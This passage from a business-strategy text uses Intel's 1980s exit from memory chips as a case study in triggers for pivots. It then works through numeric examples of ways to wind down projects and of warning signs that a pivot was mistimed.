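By then the market was crowded. Each generation of memory chips had a different winner, and Japanese producers were gaining. Rumelt explains in *Intel's Fall From Grace* that their factories were more automated and that they invested far more in controlling the production process, so they made fewer defective chips and had lower costs. Meanwhile Intel had developed the microprocessor, the chip that carries out a computer's instructions, and earned much better margins on it than on memory.

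Intel's planners gave scarce silicon wafers to the products with the highest margin per wafer, according to Robert Burgelman's 1994 study of the company's exit from memory chips. Suppose a factory can process 1,000 wafers a week, and a wafer of processors earns $1,000 while a wafer of memory chips earns $400. The planner fills the processor orders first. If those orders grow from 300 to 800 wafers, memory production falls from 700 to 200, although no one has decided to leave the memory business.

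Over several years, this rule moved most of Intel's capacity to other products. By the time top managers took up the question at the end of 1984, only one of Intel's eight factories still made DRAMs. Senior managers had continued to see memory as central to the company, and Intel was still spending heavily on memory research, which the rule for factories did not cover.

Intel formally decided to leave the memory chip business in 1985. Andrew Grove, then its president, later recalled asking Gordon Moore, the chief executive, what a new chief executive would do if the board replaced them both. Moore answered that he would get the company out of memory chips. Grove suggested that they walk out the door, come back in and do it themselves. In effect, they imagined the new decision-maker that Boulding, Morgan and Staelin had to bring in from outside. Intel then laid off workers and closed plants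 as it left the business.

Intel's rule had some features of a good trigger. It used a number that planners already collected, and a higher margin led to more capacity without a meeting about the company's identity. But the rule could respond only to existing margins. In the ten-team example, a rule based on current yields would keep all ten teams on floor work until the upside scenario had begun. It would then move the last four as readily as the other six, so an organisation with a floor would have to exempt those four.

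The Intel case is a single example, chosen for study because it succeeded. A company that used the same rule to withdraw resources from a product just before its market recovered would be less famous. The account also relies partly on managers' later recollections. Nobody can tell how long Intel would have stayed in the memory business without the rule, since Japanese competition might have forced it out anyway. Rumelt adds that Intel's microprocessor business was already profitable and growing, which made leaving easier. Most organisations considering a pivot don't yet have such a business to move into.

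### Five ways to leave a floor project

Once the board has decided to move a team, it has to choose what happens to the team's old work:

| Method | When it fits | What it keeps | How fast the organisation can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | Little work remains and most of the value comes at the end | The completed result | No need to reverse, but a new project starts from scratch |
| Hand over | Another organisation can and will run it | The service, but not control of it | Slowly, and only as the agreement allows |
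| Reduce to maintenance | A small staff can preserve most of the value | Service to existing users, permits and contacts | Within weeks or months |
| Suspend | The scenario may soon prove false and users can wait | Equipment, records and the right to resume | Within months, but more slowly the longer the pause |
| Close | The project has little value in the likely scenario | Money from sales, and the staff's full attention for other work | After a year or more, if at all |

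Handing a safe project to a partner can greatly reduce the loss from a pivot. Suppose the partner can run the project at 80 percent of its former yield, and the organisation values the results equally whoever produces them. Moving the team loses only 1 unit in the base case, because the partner provides 8 of the original 10 units and the team provides 1 from its upside work. In the upside scenario, the move gains 29.6 units. If switching itself causes no losses, the break-even probability falls from 0.24 to 0.03. These figures assume that the partner's staff had nothing useful to do before. If they leave equally good work to take over the project, most of the benefit of handing it over disappears.

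Maintenance suits an organisation that must run two lines of work anyway. It seldom suits one that could otherwise concentrate on a single line, though it is attractive because it looks like a way to avoid choosing. Say that half a team can keep a project producing 7 units in the base case and 1.5 in the upside scenario, while the other half does upside work. Together they produce 7.5 units in the base case and 16.5 in the upside scenario. Ignoring switching costs, this is the best use of the team when the upside scenario has a probability between 0.15 and 0.33. If the project is the organisation's last one on floor work, and running a second line uses up half a team's output, the range shrinks to between 0.15 and 0.17.

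Suspending a project keeps open the choice to resume it, but only for a limited time, because the team's experience fades and its former members may leave. Each suspended project should have a deadline by which the organisation either resumes it or sells the equipment. Otherwise the organisation keeps paying rent on a project that it has in practice closed.

### Staff and the people who rely on the project

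People who use a project may have made plans based on the organisation's promise to continue it. A clinic can't sensibly stop in the middle of its patients' treatment, even if the upside scenario is almost certain, but it can stop admitting new patients and finish treating the others. If treatment lasts six months and patients arrived at an even rate, the number remaining falls steadily to zero, and the clinic needs half of its staff on average over those six months. This delays moving a quarter of a team's yearly work to the upside scenario. At a probability of 0.6, the move gains 13.2 units a year, so keeping the promise forgoes about 3.3 units.

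The organisation should meet obligations of this kind, even when moving resources looks more valuable, unless the people concerned release it. It can weigh vaguer expectations, such as a reader's hope that a free guide will stay up to date, against the benefits of moving. In both cases, early notice helps people find a substitute. The organisation should also stop making new promises once the trigger is close, because each new user who depends on a project makes it harder to leave.

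Staff need to know which jobs will change, what training they will get and whether they can refuse. The law often requires a period of notice or consultation, and the trigger's lead time should include it. If the organisation has said the scenario could end, staff who move should also know whether their old jobs would be available again.

The four remaining floor teams may conclude from the pivot that their own work will be wound down next, and look for other jobs. Losing even one of these teams without replacing it would reduce base-case output to 36 units, which is below the floor. Managers should tell the teams that the organisation depends on them and give them a commitment with a date.

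### Signs that a pivot has gone wrong

Some problems are visible long before the final results:

| What managers can observe | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| All the evidence for the move had one cause | Too early |
| Upside teams wait for customers, permits or technology that doesn't exist yet | Too early |
| The organisation is using up its reserve faster than planned | Too early, or too many teams |
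| The indicator passed its level at several reviews and the board raised the level each time | Too late |
| Competitors already hold the best sites or contracts | Too late |
| Staff leave to do upside work elsewhere | Too late |
| Old projects have new titles but the same tasks and targets | In name only |
| Directors' meetings still deal mostly with floor projects | In name only |

None of these signs is conclusive. A team may wait for a permit after a well-timed move, and staff leave for many reasons. Managers should compare what they see with what they wrote down when they set the trigger. If they expected upside teams to wait three months for permits, a two-month wait doesn't suggest that they moved too early.

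A pivot in name only is the easiest of the three to check, because the organisation can count its teams. If the board announced that six teams would move, and a year later two are on upside work and four have only renamed their old projects, the organisation still has eight floor teams. In the upside scenario, it produces 76 units that year instead of the 188 it would have produced with six upside teams, before switching costs.
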